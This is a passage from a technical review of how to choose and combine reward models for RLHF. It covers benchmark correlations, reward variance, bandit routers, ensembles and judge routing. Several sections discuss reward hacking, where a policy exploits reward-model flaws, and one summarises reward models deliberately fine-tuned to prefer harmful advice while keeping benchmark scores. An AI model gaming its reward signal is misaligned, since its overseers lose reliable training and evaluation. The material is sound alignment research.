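| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
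| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 1189 |
| *No further training* | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 |

The size of the reward model did not predict how well the policy scored. The policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 1204, and the one trained with a 340-billion-parameter model scored 1172. The margins of error are roughly nine points either way, so the two ranges do not overlap. A gap of 32 points means that people would prefer the first policy in about 55% of comparisons. Four of the nine reward models did not improve the policy, while the best one closed most of the gap to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which scored 1228.

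Accuracy on checkable answers correlates at about 0.6 with the Arena scores in the table. That figure depends on two models, Athene-RM-70B at the top and the Skywork Gemma model near the bottom. Among the other seven, the correlation is close to zero.

Frick and colleagues compared many such metrics. The best predictor was ranking accuracy on 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena, and their evaluations reached a correlation of 0.77 with the final human scores. A reward model's accuracy in reproducing the overall ranking of 20 well-known language models had almost no predictive value. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the result, at least among these top models. However, with only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the team chose the best predictors after seeing the results. The test also used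 one base model and DPO, in which the policy trains on a fixed set of answers and has less opportunity to exploit the reward model than in reinforcement learning.

A reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the outcome of training better than its average score did. Frick and colleagues suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one domain. An average can also hide a dangerous flaw, as *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) shows with reward models deliberately fine-tuned to prefer harmful advice. Two such models, built on Llama, chose the harmful answer in 86 to 97% of held-out pairs. Their overall benchmark scores fell by less than 5.5 points and stayed above that of an unmodified model built on Qwen, so a program that selects by benchmark score would have chosen either of them over the Qwen model.

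### Good for picking answers, less so for training

*RewardBench 2* tests two uses of a reward model. One is best-of-N sampling, in which the policy writes *N* answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, without any training. Malik and colleagues did this with 113 reward models and 16 answers per prompt, on tasks that included mathematics, coding and factual questions. The benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. The reward models ranged from weak to excellent, which makes a high correlation easier to reach, but the benchmark is clearly useful for choosing a reward model for best-of-N sampling.

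They then used PPO to train policies with 17 different reward models, starting each policy from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned model from the Allen Institute for AI. Poor reward models produced poor policies, but policy quality levelled off above a benchmark score of about 50, with reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 producing policies of similar quality.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse than that. Their developers had built them from a different starting model than the policy's. This happened even when the two starting models were closely related. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the same Llama base model, yet reward models built on the Instruct version often failed to improve the Tulu policy. Changing the KL penalty did not fix this. Performance also dropped when the reward model's training prompts came from a different collection than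 the policy's. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a leading reward model's data and training method to their own starting model instead of downloading the finished model.

Reward models with similar benchmark scores can produce very different policies, and the training reward may not reveal the difference. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, two generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing an answer. The two models scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks. The team then trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each. The training reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

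Lai and colleagues trace the difference to correct verdicts reached for the wrong reasons. In their example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but does so because it has bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts can learn to write bullet points instead of being sympathetic. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that missed the point, against 40% for Qwen3-14B. The team's fidelity score, which counts only correct verdicts with sound reasons, is 31% for RRM-32B and 45% for Qwen3-14B. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and judged whether each model's reasons matched them, so its own high fidelity score is weak evidence, but this affects the comparison between the other two much less. The larger uncertainty is that the written reasons may not be what produced the verdict.

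*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained with it, and similarly accurate reward models led to different policies.

### Small differences in reward slow learning

Ranking accuracy depends only on the order of a reward model's scores. Best-of-N sampling uses only that order, and Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are and how often the policy gives each answer.

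A simplified policy shows why. Suppose the policy keeps a separate number, called a logit, for each possible answer *y*, and a higher logit makes the answer more likely. Policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, change the logit at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\theta_y}{dt}=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big),\qquad V=\sum_{y}\pi(y)\,r(y)$$

where π(*y*) is the answer's current probability and *V* is the policy's average reward. An answer gains ground if it scores above average, and the change is proportional to how often the policy gives it.

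When a policy is equally likely to give either of two answers, training it with a reward model that scores them 0.9 and 0.1 initially changes their logits at rates of +0.2 and −0.2. With a reward model that scores them 0.51 and 0.49, the rates are only +0.005 and −0.005. Both reward models are 100% accurate, but the policy initially learns 40 times faster with the first.

Razin and colleagues capture this with reward variance, the average squared distance of the rewards from their mean over the policy's own answers:

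$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y')]\big)^2\Big]$$

In the example, the variance is 0.16 for the first reward model and 0.0001 for the second. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies the variance by 100, so variances are comparable only when the reward models use a common scale. On that scale, low variance means that a reward model gives nearly the same reward to the answers this policy is likely to produce, even if it separates other answers well.

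The team proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. A 1,000-fold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to both the true reward and the proxy. It also implies that no reward model is best for every policy, because a model's scores can vary widely across one policy's answers but only slightly across another's.

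To test the theory, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of true human preferences. They built five reward models from different mixtures of training data, ranging from only the policy's own answers to only answers from other models. They also constructed an artificial sixth that ranked all answers exactly as ArmoRM did but gave them scores that were closer together.

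| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on half of each | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| Trained on other models' answers | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

The perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes over the data, training on a learned proxy even worked better than training directly on the true reward. Reward models that did well on other models' answers but poorly on the policy's own trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. An ordinary benchmark, which uses answers from other models, would have scored the third model in the table 13 points higher than the first.

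Across the six reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass. Accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28, which was negative largely because of the artificial model. A simple average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

A reward model with high variance can move the policy quickly, but it also needs to be accurate to move it in the right direction. In tests of four public reward models on several policies, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance every time and produced the largest rise in its own reward. It was also inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise to match. In longer runs with a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner than in training on the true reward, and it could fall.

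### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), by part of the same Princeton group, examines which mistakes matter. The paper defines an error as any answer whose proxy reward differs from its true reward.

Their most surprising result is that an error can speed up learning. In one demonstration, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all others have −1. The table applies the logit formula to three answers with these rewards and invented starting probabilities.

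| | Best answer | Mediocre answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Starting probability | 2% | 28% | 70% |
| Change in logit, true reward | +0.029 | +0.352 | −0.381 |
| Change in logit, mediocre answer wrongly scored −1 | +0.039 | −0.011 | −0.028 |

With the true reward, the policy's average reward starts at −0.456, and the best and mediocre answers both score well above it. But the mediocre answer is 14 times as common as the best one, so its logit grows 12 times as fast, and soon the policy gives it almost every time. Once the probabilities are 1% for the best answer, 98% for the mediocre one and 1% for the worst, the average reward is 0.784 and the best answer's advantage is only 0.216. Its logit then grows by 0.002, compared with 0.016 for the mediocre answer, and training stalls. If the mediocre answer is wrongly scored −1, the best answer is the only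 one above average from the start, and the policy moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues proved that the delay caused by the mediocre answer can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough.

The same reasoning sorts other errors by their effect:

| Error in the proxy reward | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|
| Wrong score, but below the policy's average reward | Benign, unless the answer was the best one |
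| Wrong score for an answer the policy almost never gives | Benign |
| Low score for a common, mediocre answer | Can be beneficial |
| Middling score for a common, bad answer | Harmful, because the policy can stall there |
| Top score for a bad answer | Harmful, because it can lead to reward hacking |

The claim in the second row holds only up to a certain length of training. In the proof, the probability of the wrongly scored answers must be below a threshold that shrinks exponentially as training continues. An answer too rare to matter in a short run can therefore matter in a long one, especially if its score is very high. A developer planning a long run can't dismiss a scoring error just because the starting policy never exploits it.

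The theory also assumes a single prompt, and its stalling result assumes that answers share no features. In a real language model, learning one answer changes the probability of similar ones, so moving towards the mediocre answer may do no harm if it resembles the best one.

An experiment with Qwen3-1.7B shows that the stalling can happen in practice. The team trained the model with GRPO on prompts with two added constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while giving a point only for meeting both could teach it both. Exceptions included pairs that the model learned quickly with half points and failed to learn without them.

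### An accuracy score that allows for harmless errors

Shang and colleagues turned the first row of the table into a new metric, harm-aware ranking accuracy. It ignores a wrong ranking if all the rejected answers score below the policy's average reward, because such answers are unlikely to gain probability:

$$\mathrm{HAcc}(r)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\Big[\max_{k}\,r(x_i,y_{i,k}^{-})<\max\big\{r(x_i,y_i^{+}),\,\bar V(x_i)\big\}\Big]$$

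Here *V̄*(*x*) is the average score the reward model gives to a sample of the policy's own answers. Suppose this average is 0.5, and the reward model scores the preferred answer 0.2 and the rejected one 0.3. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but the new metric does not. If the rejected answer scored 0.7 instead, both metrics would count an error.

The team tested the metric with 13 reward models and four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. They trained each language model with each reward model three times using RLOO, which, like GRPO, compares several answers to the same prompt. They again used ArmoRM as a substitute for the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also tended to sacrifice less of the gain possible with the best reward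 model than choosing by ordinary accuracy did.

Even with this improvement, the rank correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation would need to reach about 0.56 to be statistically distinguishable from zero. A variant that gave more weight to answers the policy was likely to write did not consistently help. Results were similar with the *RewardBench 2* examples, with another set of prompts, and with a GPT model as the judge of the final policies. These correlations are far below the 0.77 that Frick and colleagues found with DPO and human votes, but the two studies differ in so many ways that the reason is unclear.

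### Which model to build a reward model from

A developer who copies a recipe still has to choose a language model to start from. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models with up to about 10 billion parameters, tuning the learning rate for each, in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*. At the time, half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench used a Llama 3 model. Replacing Llama with the best alternative of similar size raised the score by 3 to 14%, and models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families were consistently better.

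Trying 40 starting models is expensive, so the team tested whether existing benchmarks could predict the best ones. Scores on many ordinary language model benchmarks had correlations of 0.8 or more with the final reward model score, but the top five models on a benchmark often included only two or three of the five best starting models. A regression that combined four benchmarks with the number of parameters improved the overlap in the top five to ten by 18% on average. A search program could use such a regression to make a shortlist before training any reward models.

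The score also depended on the starting model's stage of training. A reward model built on the Llama 3.1 8B base scored 72.9, and one built on its Tulu 3 supervised fine-tuned version scored 84.2. Starting from versions with further alignment training lowered the score by 3 to 5%.

All of these gains are on RewardBench, which correlated negatively with human votes in the test by Frick and colleagues. Ahrabian and colleagues' results favour moving from Llama to Qwen or Gemma, but the PPO runs by Malik and colleagues suggest that this would hurt a developer whose policy is a Llama model. Nobody has yet tested the two effects against each other, so for now the safer choice is a starting model from the policy's own family for reinforcement learning and the highest-scoring starting model for best-of-N sampling.

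### Personal preferences are harder still

The benchmarks so far assume that one answer is better for everyone. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses pairs in which the preferred answer meets a particular user's wishes and the rejected one was written to ignore them. Human raters gave both kinds of answer good marks for general quality, but rated the preferred ones somewhat higher. The most accurate reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 76% in its best subject area. Most of the tests left out the user's history, so the reward models had no information about the user's wishes. Accuracy well above 50% in those tests must therefore partly reflect general quality. Simply adding the history to the prompt lowered accuracy.

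Ma and colleagues then used PPO to train a half-billion-parameter policy with each of six reward models. The rank correlation between benchmark scores and policy performance was 0.37, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two earlier benchmarks of personal preferences. For best-of-N sampling it was 0.26. They describe their benchmark as a faithful predictor, but with only six reward models even a correlation of 0.8 could be chance. The confidence intervals they report for each reward model's accuracy are narrow because there are many test questions, which does not make up for having few reward models.

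Personalized systems often use a reward model to steer the choice of each word as the answer is written, instead of training a policy for every user. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, found that the reward model's accuracy is a poor guide there too. They measured how often the combined system of language model and reward model preferred the right answer. On a summarization task, the rank correlation between this measure and the reward model's own accuracy was between 0.08 and 0.31. One method had 77% accuracy by itself but only 50 to 55% when combined with a language model. In another test, methods whose accuracy differed by 20 points produced text of almost the same quality. These figures do not carry over directly to reinforcement learning, because steering also requires the reward model to score unfinished sentences.

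A benchmark for the specific task may help a little. *PRMB* (2026), which covers counselling conversations, had a rank correlation of 0.70 with best-of-N results on counselling, compared with 0.63 for *RewardBench 2*. Judging by the reported p-values, this comparison involved about nine reward models, far too few to establish that the specialized benchmark is better.

### Measuring the reward model with its policy

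A selection program should therefore test each reward model on the policy it will train. The program can first use a leaderboard to discard the weakest candidates, then sample answers from the starting policy on the actual training prompts and score them with each remaining candidate. Ten answers to each of 500 prompts make 5,000 answers, about 2% of the number scored in one InstructGPT training run, and the same answers can be reused for every candidate. The scores can be used to calculate the reward variance and the average required for harm-aware accuracy.

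Measuring accuracy on the policy's own answers takes more work, because people or a reliable checker have to compare those answers. With 500 comparisons and an accuracy near 65%, the standard error is about two points. In the Pythia experiment, that would be enough to distinguish the best ordinary reward model (66.0%) from the worst (58.7%), but not from one at 64.0%. The program should also measure accuracy separately for each type of prompt, since the weakest category may matter more than the average. If the reward model writes out its reasons, the program can also check a sample of them.

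None of these measures predicts the result well enough to replace training. The last few candidates need to be compared in trial runs, using a score that doesn't come from any of the candidate reward models. Short trials favour reward models with high variance, including those that later lead to reward hacking, so the trials should run long enough to show whether this independent score starts to fall while the training reward keeps rising. Even then, the result holds only for the policy at the start of training, and a different reward model may suit the policy better once its answers have changed.

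## Can the choice of reward model change during training?

Software can switch between reward models while a policy trains. In their developers' tests, two systems that do this beat each reward model in their pools used alone. However, the feedback that guides the switching mostly measures how easily the policy learns a reward model's preferences, which is weak evidence of whether those preferences are right.

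### The bandit problem

A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. Playing the best machine so far earns money now, but trying another might reveal a better one. This is the multi-armed bandit problem. In a contextual bandit, the gambler also sees some information before each play, and which machine is best can depend on that information.

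Here the bandit's machines are the reward models and its context is the prompt. No reward model is best on every kind of prompt. On *RewardBench 2*, for example, the top model overall scored higher than the runner-up on mathematics and safety but lower on factual accuracy. Running all *N* reward models on every answer would combine their strengths, but it takes *N* times as many calls as running one. A bandit makes only one call per answer, but it gets no information about how the other reward models would have done.

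### LASeR: one reward model per batch

*LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to use a bandit this way in RLHF. For each batch of 16 prompts, the bandit picks one of four reward models, each with 7 billion parameters. The policy writes 30 answers per prompt, the chosen reward model scores them, and the software forms ten pairs per prompt, each with a better and a worse answer. The policy trains on these pairs with DPO, and the bandit receives a feedback number *f* between 0 and 1 before the next batch begins.

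The bandit algorithm, LinUCB, describes a batch by a vector **z**, the average of the policy's internal representations of the prompts. It picks the reward model *k* with the highest value of

$$\mathbf{z}^{\top}\theta_k+\alpha\sqrt{\mathbf{z}^{\top}A_k^{-1}\mathbf{z}},\qquad \theta_k=A_k^{-1}\mathbf{b}_k$$

The first term uses past batches to predict the feedback. The second is large when reward model *k* has labelled few similar batches, so it encourages exploration, like the upper confidence bound in Bayesian optimization. After training on the batch, the software updates only the chosen reward model's record, adding **zz**ᵀ to *A_k* and *f***z** to **b**_k.

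The table gives accuracy for a Llama-3-8B policy, averaged over school mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions and yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning.

| Source of the training labels | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 71.83% |
| Average score of all four reward models | 73.65% |
| A random reward model for each batch | 74.74% |
| The reward model ranked highest on RewardBench | 74.87% |
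| The best single reward model in hindsight | 75.13% |
| Pairs on which the four agree most | 75.41% |
| LASeR | 76.32% |

LASeR scored 2.67 points higher than averaging and took about half as long to train. Averaging was a weak baseline, though, because the scores were log-probabilities, whose scale can differ between models, so one reward model can dominate the average. LASeR scored 0.91 points higher than the method that used agreement between rankings instead of raw scores. On open-ended requests from real users, GPT-4o chose LASeR's policy over the one trained on averaged scores in 73% of comparisons, and over the one trained with the leaderboard's top reward model in 56%.

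The bandit's choices often matched the reward models' strengths on RewardBench. It used the Qwen reward model for about half of the mathematics requests and used the OLMo and Eurus models more for creative writing.

Two side experiments suggest that continual adaptation contributed little on the reasoning tasks. In one, Nguyen and colleagues trained the bandit on user requests, froze it, and used it to train a new policy on reasoning. Accuracy was 76.24%, almost the same as with a bandit that kept learning. In the other, they replaced LinUCB with Exp3, a bandit that ignores the prompt and tracks only how well each reward model has done so far. The three scores with Exp3 average 76.39%. Each reasoning dataset had its own training run, so the prompts within a run were probably too alike for a bandit to benefit from taking them into account.

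### BayesianRouter: starting from labelled pairs

LASeR starts with no information about the reward models, and it has to use the same one for a whole batch even when the prompts differ. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) presents BayesianRouter, which is designed to fix both problems.

Before training the policy, they ran four small reward models on 50,402 answer pairs with known preferences and recorded which models picked the preferred answer in each pair. They then trained an offline router on the cases where one reward model was right and another was wrong. The router turns a prompt and its two answers into a vector **h**, and learns a vector *E_k* for each reward model so that **h**ᵀ*E_k* is higher for the models that get such pairs right.

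During DPO training, the software treats each reward model's vector as uncertain. It describes the vector by a normal distribution with mean μ_k and covariance Σ_k, and sets the starting mean to *E_k*. For every new pair it uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random vector from each distribution and picks the reward model with the highest resulting score:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{w}}_k\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu_k,\Sigma_k),\qquad k^{*}=\arg\max_k\;\mathbf{h}^{\top}\tilde{\mathbf{w}}_k$$

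Suppose that for one pair, reward model A has a predicted score of 0.60 and reward model B has a predicted score of 0.50. A's standard deviation is only 0.05 because it has labelled many similar pairs, while B's is 0.20. If the draws are 0.58 for A and 0.71 for B, B labels the pair. Over many draws, B's is higher about 31% of the time. Until its records changed, LinUCB would choose B every time at α = 1, where the upper bounds are 0.65 for A and 0.70 for B, and A every time at α = 0.5. Wu and Lu found that LinUCB often settled on one reward model after a few batches.

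If B then labels 25 similar pairs and the feedback averages only 0.2, its predicted score falls to 0.35 and its standard deviation to 0.14, assuming the noise variance of 1 used in the paper's experiments. B now wins about 5% of the draws, so the router rarely uses it for such pairs. The router can still return to B if the policy changes and B starts to do better.

The next table compares the trained policies. The first two columns give the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the policy to the fine-tuned model it started from, and the last two give accuracy.

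| Source of the labels | AlpacaEval 2 | Chat-Arena-Hard | School mathematics | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single reward model for that test | 61.86% | 64.80% | 74.53% | 57.03% |
| Majority vote of all four | 60.75% | 63.40% | 74.22% | 56.71% |
| LASeR | 60.50% | 62.40% | 74.00% | 56.35% |
| Offline router alone | 61.61% | 64.40% | 74.68% | 56.85% |
| BayesianRouter | 63.23% | 66.20% | 75.66% | 57.39% |

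BayesianRouter came first on all of these tests and on a fifth, MT-Bench, which has only 80 prompts. On the four tests in the table, it beat the best single reward model by 0.4 to 1.4 points. With 1,319 mathematics problems, one accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so no single lead is convincing, but it is encouraging that BayesianRouter led on all five tests. LASeR did worse than the best single reward model on every test. Its pool of reward models was different from the one in its own study and the training was shorter, but a team still can't assume that a bandit will beat a good fixed choice.

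Wu and Lu designed BayesianRouter for DPO and related methods, and did not test it with PPO. DPO uses the reward models only to determine which answer is better, so their scales do not matter. PPO uses the scores themselves, so switching between a reward model that scores from 0 to 1 and one that scores from −10 to 10 would change the size of the updates as well as the preferences behind them. The router also gets its feedback from the DPO loss, which PPO does not compute.

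### How the bandit learns whether it chose well

A reward model's label doesn't come with a measure of how good the choice of reward model was, so both systems use the policy's training loss as a substitute. LASeR uses the negative of the loss on a batch, measured after training on that batch. For reasoning tasks, this loss includes a second term that is low when the policy already gives the preferred answers a high probability. BayesianRouter subtracts the loss on each pair from the batch's average loss. Both then rescale the result against its past values, so that anything below the 20th percentile becomes 0 and anything above the 80th becomes 1.

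The DPO loss depends on how far training has already moved the policy towards one answer over the other:

$$m=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}$$

If the reward model prefers *y*₁, the loss is −log σ(*m*). If it prefers *y*₂, the loss is −log σ(−*m*), which is larger by *m*. So on a given pair, a reward model gets better feedback for agreeing with the direction in which the policy has already moved, regardless of which answer is actually better.

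LASeR can therefore favour a reward model whose preferences are easy to learn. Suppose one reward model checks the reasoning in mathematics answers and another always prefers the longer answer. Length is simple to learn, so after some training the policy has moved far towards longer answers (*m* = 2.0) and only slightly towards correct ones (*m* = 0.2). The loss is 0.13 on the length model's labels and 0.60 on the reasoning model's. If the 20th and 80th percentiles of past negative losses are −0.65 and −0.15, LASeR's feedback is 1 for the length model and 0.10 for the reasoning model. The bandit then picks the length model more often, the policy moves further towards long answers, and the gap in feedback grows.

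Training loss can reveal inconsistent labels, because a policy can't learn labels that contradict one another and their loss stays high. This probably explains why LASeR's accuracy fell only slightly when Nguyen and colleagues added random noise to the reward models' scores. At one noise level, it fell by 0.55 points, compared with 1.6 for a method that used the reward models in a fixed order. However, training loss doesn't reveal a consistent preference for long answers.

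Nguyen and colleagues justify their signal by arguing that a fine-tuned policy can already tell good answers from bad ones to some extent. In their test, Llama-3-8B gave the better answer a slightly higher probability in most pairs. A label that fits the policy is then more likely to be right than wrong. But the signal helps least on prompts where the policy is mistaken, which is where it most needs correction.

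They also tried basing the bandit's feedback on whether the answers were correct. For each pair, the feedback was 1 if the preferred answer was correct and the rejected one wrong, −1 if the reverse was true, and 0 otherwise. Average accuracy fell to 73.87%, lower than when the reward model was chosen at random. This is the best evidence for using the training loss as feedback, but it is hard to interpret. Many pairs contain two correct or two wrong answers, and the bandit learns nothing from these. Correct labels are also not always useful, since Razin and colleagues showed that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy slowly. A reward model's value depends partly on how easily the policy learns from it, so a good feedback signal might need to include both correctness and ease of learning.

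Wu and Lu ran the most direct test of whether the loss leads to correct labels. They replaced the policy's answers with 2,939 pairs from *RewardBench 2* on which at least one of the four reward models was right, and counted how often the chosen reward model picked the better answer.

| Way of choosing the reward model | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| At random | 84.48% |
| LASeR | 85.54% |
| BayesianRouter without its offline router | 85.68% |
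| Always the best single reward model | 87.65% |
| Offline router alone | 87.92% |
| BayesianRouter | 88.23% |

With feedback from the loss, both bandits scored about one point higher than choosing at random, but two points lower than always using the best reward model. Nearly all of BayesianRouter's accuracy came from the labelled pairs. Adding the online feedback to the offline router corrected about nine more labels out of 2,939, which could easily be due to chance. The offline router was nine points better than the best single reward model on pairs like those it had trained on, but only 0.3 points better on these less familiar pairs.

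Comparing losses more fairly helped. The version without an offline router reached 87.72% when the software computed the loss that each reward model's label would have caused on the same pair, and rewarded the bandit if its choice was no worse than average. This requires calling all the reward models, which removes the saving that justified using a bandit. It also still rewards agreement with the policy. That worked here because the reward models were right about 84% of the time on average, so a policy trained on their labels would usually prefer the better response. If most reward models in a pool made the same mistake, this method would reward the bandit for choosing them.

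Nguyen and colleagues warn that a bandit might wrongly favour a reward model built on the same language model as the policy, but the PPO runs by Malik and colleagues suggest that such reward models often train the policy better. A bandit guided by loss can't distinguish a reward model that suits the policy from one that merely shares its tendencies. Labels checked by people could be used to tell them apart. A BayesianRouter run uses about 80,000 pairs, so checking 1% of them would take 800 human judgements, which could correct the router as the policy changes.

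### Averaging reward models or taking the lowest score

An ensemble scores every answer with all the reward models, so it doesn't need feedback to choose among them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance.

Suppose five reward models score an honest answer 1.5 each. A second answer exploits a flaw in one of them and gets 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6. The second answer has the higher mean, 2 to 1.5, but the honest one has the higher minimum, 1.5 to 1. The variance of the second answer's scores is 4, so with λ = 0.5 its penalized score is 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0, which is also below the honest answer's 1.5. Taking the lowest score protects the policy as long as at least one reward model does not overrate the answer, but a single reward model that underrates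 a good answer can also block it.

Coste and colleagues trained small reward models that differed only in their random seeds, on data in which they had flipped a quarter of the labels. They treated the scores of a much larger reward model as the true reward. In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles of five improved the final true reward by up to about 75% over a single reward model. Averaging the ensemble's scores still led to over-optimization, but the two cautious methods did not. With PPO, the cautious methods needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent over-optimization, while a single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final reward.

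All of these methods depend on the reward models making different mistakes. If *J* reward models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation ρ, the error of their mean has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\rho\,\sigma^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{J}$$

With four independent reward models, the variance falls to 0.25 of a single model's. If the models are correlated with ρ = 0.56, it falls only to 0.67, and adding more models with the same correlation cannot bring it below 0.56. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, measured real ensembles of four and found them equivalent to about 1.5 independent models, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.56.

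They also proved that no method can detect a shared error from the scores alone. If every reward model overrates confident answers by one point, the scores are the same as they would be if confident answers really were one point better. The variance penalty does not help, because the reward models agree. Afrin and Shihab note that earlier experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles work better when their members differ from pretraining onwards than when they differ only in fine-tuning. Even then, training still exploited the errors that all members shared.

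Sampling more answers offsets the ensemble's protection. In best-of-N sampling with *K* answers, the winner's expected overstatement is at most √(2*v* ln *K*), where *v* is the variance of the ensemble's error. This limit holds if the errors average zero and extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution. With σ = 1 and 16 answers, the limit is 2.35 for one reward model and 1.93 for the four correlated ones. With 63 answers, the ensemble's limit rises to 2.35, the same as for one reward model with 16.

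Afrin and Shihab's test used 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Five evaluators chose correct answers slightly more often than one did, but none of the more elaborate ways of combining them reliably beat the plain mean. The policy solved only 3% of the problems, so the test could not detect small differences. The extra caution of those methods may also matter less with 32 answers than with the 12,500 that Coste and colleagues used.

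The main computational burden of an ensemble is scoring. With five reward models, a run the size of InstructGPT's would need 1.28 million scores instead of 256,000. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) calls ensembles impractical for this reason, and adds that organizations typically train only one reward model per domain. Having only one reward model is also a problem for bandits, which need a pool to choose from.

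Developers can also keep every reward and change the weights during training. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) reports better trade-offs between objectives this way than with fixed weights. But a good signal has to guide the changes. In the LASeR study, an ensemble that adjusted its weights after every batch averaged 74.05%, less than choosing one reward model at random for each batch.

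### Calling a stronger judge when the reward model is unsure

Another way to use limited compute is to keep one small reward model and send only unfamiliar pairs to a stronger judge. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the difference in reward between two answers, along with an uncertainty that grows as the pair becomes less like the training data. Pairs above an uncertainty threshold go to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, as the judge. The method needs no feedback from the policy's loss, and it works in reinforcement learning as well as on fixed pairs, because RLOO and GRPO need only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt.

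On RM-Bench, a benchmark in which style can mislead a reward model, the reward model alone ranked 68.0% of pairs correctly. When Xu and colleagues sent the most uncertain 44% of pairs to the judge, accuracy rose to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% when they sent the same number at random. Sending every pair to the judge gave 88.1%.

The gains in the trained policy were much smaller. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the policy's win rate was 28.1% without the judge, 29.8% with the judge on 18% of pairs, and 28.5% with random routing. Sending about 6% of pairs to the judge at random gave 26.5%, lower than not using the judge, so differences of one or two points may be noise. The method also assumes that the judge is right, and it never checks pairs on which the reward model is confident but wrong.

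*Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) extends the idea to choosing between judges under a cost constraint. It defines the problem on pairs with known preferences, so the choice can be evaluated against a standard outside the policy's own training, as in BayesianRouter's offline stage. However, this requires preference labels, which become less informative as the policy's answers diverge from the ones people labelled.

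## Can an LLM judge be configured automatically?

Software can configure an LLM judge that agrees with people about as often as a widely used hand-written one and costs less than half as much to run. It is less clear whether such a judge makes a good training reward. Published searches rank judges by how well they reproduce a fixed set of labels, but in two 2026 experiments the judge that reproduced the labels best did not always train the best policy.

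Judges are much easier to search over than training settings, because testing one only means running it on answers that people have already compared.

### The parts of a judge

| Part | Common options |
|---|---|
| Language model | open or closed, from a few billion parameters upwards |
| Prompt | criteria, grading steps, a reference answer |
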